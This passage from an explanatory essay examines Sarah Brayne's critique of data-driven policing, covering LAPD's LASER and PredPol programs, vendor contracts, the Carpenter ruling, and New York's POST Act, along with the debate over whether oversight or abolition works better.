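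The LAPD's dealings with Flock Safety, one of its three suppliers of plate readers, show why a contract's wording matters. Under a 2023 agreement, Flock could use data provided through its service for any purpose. Officers also use Flock's application to search readings from about 1,500 patrol cars fitted with another company's cameras, and the inspector general found no written agreement on how Flock must protect those readings. In July 2026, the department announced that, because of concerns about data ownership, it would not renew its contract with Flock. Less than a week later, it was renegotiating the deal with stronger privacy protections (Rogelberg, 2026).

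Palantir still sells to police elsewhere. In May 2026, London's Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime blocked a £50 million contract between the company and the Metropolitan Police because the force had not held a sufficiently competitive process. Palantir threatened to sue, and its British chief executive accused the mayor of "putting politics over public safety" (Local Government Lawyer, *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*). In June, the mayor's office let the force continue its existing Palantir pilot for 12 months while it held an open competition (Police Professional, *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*, 2026).

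## What public oversight has she called for, and would it work?

Brayne wants police to disclose their surveillance tools, justify them before using them widely, and give outsiders the data to evaluate them. She has described these aims in her book, in interviews and in a talk to legislators, but has not developed them into a detailed plan. New York and Los Angeles have each tried part of what she describes, with different results.

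### Why oversight fails now

Brayne thinks police algorithms mostly move discretion to an earlier stage, where fewer people can see it, although police often present them as a replacement for an officer's judgment. In *I Warn Against Technological Utopianism*, an interview with Sándor (2021), she said the discretion shifts to decisions about data collection.

Under LASER, for example, a man stopped for jaywalking knew about the stop, and a bystander might film it. But somebody had already decided that stops would raise a person's score. That decision affected everyone the program scored, and none of them had a chance to object.

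The law also lags behind the technology. On Stats + Stories, Brayne said detectives are often unsure whether they may collect certain data or search a database, or whether anyone would find out if they did. She thought most police use of data fell into this gray area. A detective trying to solve a homicide will be tempted to search anyway. She told Probable Causation that police also have a reason to keep some methods quiet, because they don't know whether the methods would hold up in court.

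Defense lawyers are "often kind of horrified" by her findings, Brayne said, because they had no idea how their clients came under suspicion. They might not know, for instance, why officers were outside a client's house. Courts can exclude evidence that police obtained illegally, but Brayne considers this rule inadequate for big data policing, according to Galoob. Lawyers can't challenge searches they don't know about, and people whom police stop and release may never go to court.

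Public records requests have a similar weakness. Anyone can file one, but Brayne pointed out on This is Democracy that the requester needs to know exactly what to ask for, such as the name of a program or contract. A resident who had never heard of Operation LASER could hardly request its scoring rules.

### What Carpenter changed

Brayne was finishing her book when the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and she kept a highlighted blank section marked "TBD" for the result. Police had used phone company records to trace the past movements of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company have no reasonable expectation that it will stay private. The Court still held that getting more than six days of these location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable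 searches.

On Probable Causation, she said the Court had basically sidestepped the doctrine. Many people need a phone for work, and a phone constantly records where it is, so they don't really volunteer their location. She thought the same reasoning might protect data from license plate readers and social media. But she added that lawyers were better placed to judge, and that it wasn't yet clear what the lower courts would do.

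Di Bella mentions the "mosaic theory", which holds that collecting data on a large scale can amount to an unreasonable search. Plate readers fit this theory fairly well, because months of readings reveal far more about a driver than a single one does. If courts accepted the theory, a detective might need a warrant to see the longer history. *Carpenter* would restrict LASER much less, because LASER's points came mainly from the police's own records.

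Galoob raises a harder problem. Suppose the facts police have about someone don't justify stopping him, but software labels him suspicious when police enter those same facts. The software has added no evidence, but Galoob thinks a court would very likely accept that label as grounds for a stop.

His example assumes that police had already considered all the facts together, which is often untrue. In the copper wire case, no single plate reading meant much until police compared the three sites. A judge would therefore need to know how the software reached its result to tell whether it had found a new connection or only restated an old suspicion.

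### What she has asked for

In January 2021 Brayne told The Intercept that "transparency is the first step towards accountability", because people can't hold an organization responsible for something they don't know it is doing. The next month, on Probable Causation, she complained that the United States had "no robust regulatory regime" for these technologies at any level of government.

She also wants people outside the police to have access to the data. She told Reshanov that she was still baffled by "the lack of data on data-driven policing", and that when her fieldwork began, departments usually adopted tools with no evidence that they worked. She doubted that anything meaningful would change if the police alone owned and could use the data.

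According to Galoob, her book recommends that police provide an independent justification for a new surveillance tool before using it on a large scale. It also recommends that people be able to understand and contest the data private companies hold about them, and that legal tests account for racial bias in data.

Her most recent known proposal came in a talk to a committee of New Mexico legislators on September 27, 2023. She argued in her slides that officials will make trade-offs implicitly if they don't make them explicitly. She listed fairness, accuracy, transparency, simplicity and privacy as values that can conflict, and called quantifying them "uncomfortable but necessary" because it would let people measure progress.

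PredPol decided privately when it rejected the fairer but less accurate method from the Indianapolis study. Under Brayne's proposal, a city would decide how much accuracy to give up in exchange for fairness, and residents could see and debate that decision.

Two days after her talk, the committee unanimously approved a letter asking state agencies about their use of artificial intelligence, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting of the Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee* (2023). She can't take sole credit, because four other academics spoke about algorithms or AI the same day she did.

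### Two kinds of audit

Brayne favors both use audits, which check who searched the data and why, and evaluations, which check whether a tool works and whom it affects. She told Sándor that outside auditors could use the digital trails officers leave to "police the police". Software like Palantir's already keeps such a trail, but according to Jotwell, nobody she interviewed could name an audit of how officers had used the software.

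She urges departments to stop measuring success by arrests. She would rather they try to solve more of the most serious crimes and reduce racial inequality. Whether a program looks successful can depend on the measure, as the dispute over LASER's 80 percent rearrest rate shows.

Police need both audits of how officers use these tools and evaluations of whether the tools reduce crime. If every officer using LASER had followed the rules, the program would have passed a use audit even though it raised people's scores each time police stopped them. An evaluation of crime rates would not reveal that an officer had looked up a neighbor out of curiosity.

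Brayne leaves most of the design open. Galoob's account of her recommendations does not mention who would judge a department's justification, how much evidence it would need, or what would happen to a department that ignored the requirement. She doesn't settle these questions in her interviews either.

### New York's disclosure law

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in June 2020, requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules for using it and any potential disparate impacts. The NYPD must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new technology. The city's inspector general for the police must audit compliance every year. The act does not require the NYPD to get the council's approval before buying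 or using a technology.

The New York City Department of Investigation published the inspector general's first findings in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022). The NYPD had largely complied with the duty to publish policies, but the policies were too vague for the inspector general to carry out the required audit. Many used identical language and did not make clear which agencies could get the data or how long police would keep it. The NYPD had also grouped related technologies under one policy. It argued that many worked in the same way and that the act didn't require an inventory of every tool, but the inspector general disagreed.

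Part of the problem was that the law required the NYPD to disclose disparate impacts of its *policy*, not of the technology. A policy can treat everyone alike even if the technology misidentifies some groups more often. Only 5 of the 36 policies discussed the possible effects of using the technology itself.

The NYPD continued to defend its approach. City & State (2024) reported that the department described new tools as "enhancements" of technologies its policies already covered. But when the mayor announced a trial of gun scanners in the subway, the department published a draft policy and gave the public 45 days to comment.

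The New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025) describes three amendments, passed in April 2025, that address several of these problems. One lets the Department of Investigation, which includes the inspector general's office, request an itemized list of the NYPD's surveillance technologies. Another requires the NYPD to name every outside organization that receives its surveillance data. The third requires regular audits of the NYPD's facial recognition, with the results posted online. The mayor returned the bill on the itemized list unsigned, and it took effect in May as New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025).

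Progress has been slow. In 2022 the inspector general recommended that the NYPD name the agencies with which it could share data. A 2025 review of the department's gang database found that its policy still needed to name them, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). In January 2026 the NYPD accepted all 13 of the review's recommendations. The audits have also not been annual. The inspector general published one POST Act report in 2022 and two in 2024, but lists none for 2025.

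The latest report, released on November 17, 2026, found that the NYPD largely complied with the act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The report includes a letter about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2, and he said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody before the case was dismissed. Legal Aid, which represented him, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

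The facial recognition policy had been public since 2021, yet disclosure did not protect Williams. It gave the inspector general and the council something to examine, and they used their findings to strengthen the law. But neither the original act nor the amendments, as the city describes them, require the NYPD to show that a tool reduces crime. New York mostly checks how police use tools, and Brayne's demand for evidence that the tools work remains largely unmet there.

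### How Los Angeles ended LASER and PredPol

Los Angeles does not appear to have adopted a disclosure law like New York's. LASER came under scrutiny because the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that wants to abolish police surveillance, obtained documents through records requests and in 2018 persuaded the inspector general to review the department's data programs.

The review, published in March 2019, found weak oversight and inconsistent criteria for labeling people "chronic offenders". Of the people with that label, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime, according to *Los Angeles Times* reporting cited in The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from 'predictive policing,' for now*. About a fifth had never been arrested for anything, according to Rahman's *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022). Reshanov notes that the inspector general also found no strong evidence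 that LASER or PredPol had reduced crime.

The finding about people with no arrests is especially damaging. Someone who has never been arrested can't have a handgun arrest and is very unlikely to have a violent criminal history or be on parole or probation. If such a person was on the list, either nearly all of their points came from alleged gang ties and being stopped, or officers didn't follow LASER's formula.

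Accounts of the list's racial makeup differ. Jotwell, citing Brayne's book, reports that half the people on it were Latino and 30 percent were Black. Rahman, citing the coalition, says nearly half were Black, about five times the Black share of the city's population. The figures may come from different lists or periods. Even 30 percent would be about three times the Black share of the population, but this comparison can't show how much of the disparity came from biased policing.

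The LAPD had suspended the point system in August 2018, and in April 2019 its chief, Michel Moore, announced that he would end the program. The Appeal describes him as bowing to the review and to criticism from community groups. Brayne gives most of the credit to the activists, writing in a passage di Bella quotes that "direct social organizing and action" ended LASER, rather than a technical fault. The inspector general's findings surely helped, but the coalition had to campaign to get the review, about seven years after LASER began.

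When the LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020, it blamed financial constraints from the pandemic, The Intercept reports. The department did not concede that the software was biased or ineffective, which made it easier to adopt something similar later.

That same month, the department announced a new framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. Rahman considers it predictive policing under a friendlier name.

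### Policing less

Brayne describes a debate between reformers, who want to improve the police, and abolitionists, who think racism is part of the institution's design and that adjusting it cannot help. She prefers less policing. On Stats + Stories, she recalled that officers on her ride-alongs answered many calls that a less punitive service could have handled better. She saw people on the worst day of their lives, and thought the arrival of the police often made it worse.

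She would use data to direct help to people who need it. A city could, for example, give health workers rather than patrol officers a list of people at high risk of being shot. Their visits would add no stops to anyone's police record, which would weaken the feedback loop. Brayne said on Probable Causation that such programs could reduce crime and inequality in theory, and that researchers should test whether they do in practice. She also acknowledged that the country does not yet have a fully viable alternative to the police.

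She also doesn't assume that health and social services are harmless. She warned on Stats + Stories that benevolent interventions can turn into a "harder edge of social control". She had once planned to study this at an emergency room in Philadelphia. Hospitals must report gunshot wounds to the police, but staff have much more discretion over what else they tell officers about a patient. If health workers shared their visit notes with detectives, the people they were trying to help could end up under closer surveillance.

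The law review article *Abolition by Algorithm* is more optimistic about the technology. It proposes "Algorithmic Abolitionism", a set of policies meant to cut policing radically and immediately. It argues that voters, at least in Democratic-leaning cities, might support large cuts to policing and prisons if serious crime did not rise. Brayne shares the goal of less policing, but she is much warier of technical solutions to social problems.

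### The case against studying and regulating surveillance

Some activists think research like Brayne's does little to change the police. Jamie Garcia, an organizer with Stop LAPD Spying, told The Intercept that it was helpful to learn what the department was doing, "but then what?" She was tired of academics discussing surveillance among themselves instead of taking their findings directly to the people being watched. Brayne replied that she hoped her work would be useful to many kinds of people, and repeated her point about transparency.

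Rahman, a lawyer and organizer with the same coalition, argues that reform expands police power. In the 1960s, outrage over police dogs and fire hoses led to federal laws to modernize the police, which he says helped pay for heavily militarized tactics. He sees data-driven policing as the latest example. He also sees a dilemma for reformers, because taking biased data away from the police leaves the biased judgment that the data was supposed to replace.

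Brayne's account of the consent decree supports part of his argument, since the decree made the LAPD want more data. But his dilemma leaves out rules that restrict what police may do, whatever information they have. For example, a city could forbid officers to stop people for minor offenses like jaywalking, which would reduce the harm from both biased scores and biased hunches.

Rahman also reports that police killed at least six people in LASER's target zones during six months of 2016. This is a serious reason to investigate the program, but it does not show that LASER caused the deaths. The department chose those zones for their gun violence, so police shootings might have been more common there anyway.

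The coalition's success against LASER supports both sides. Activists did more than any disclosure law to end the program, without accepting that the police should keep an improved version. But they relied on public records and an official review, the kinds of transparency that Brayne wants to make routine.

Slobogin, the law professor who reviewed her book for Jotwell, reaches the opposite conclusion from Rahman. He wants to regulate modern policing and calls the book "a necessary starting place" for doing so. One of Brayne's interviews shows why he might prefer rules to trusting good officers. A captain told her that person-based prediction was "a civil liberties nightmare" and that he would never adopt it, but his division did after he left. A binding rule could have prevented that, as could a ban like those that Santa Cruz, New Orleans and Oakland have variously placed on predictive policing,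 facial recognition and voice recognition.
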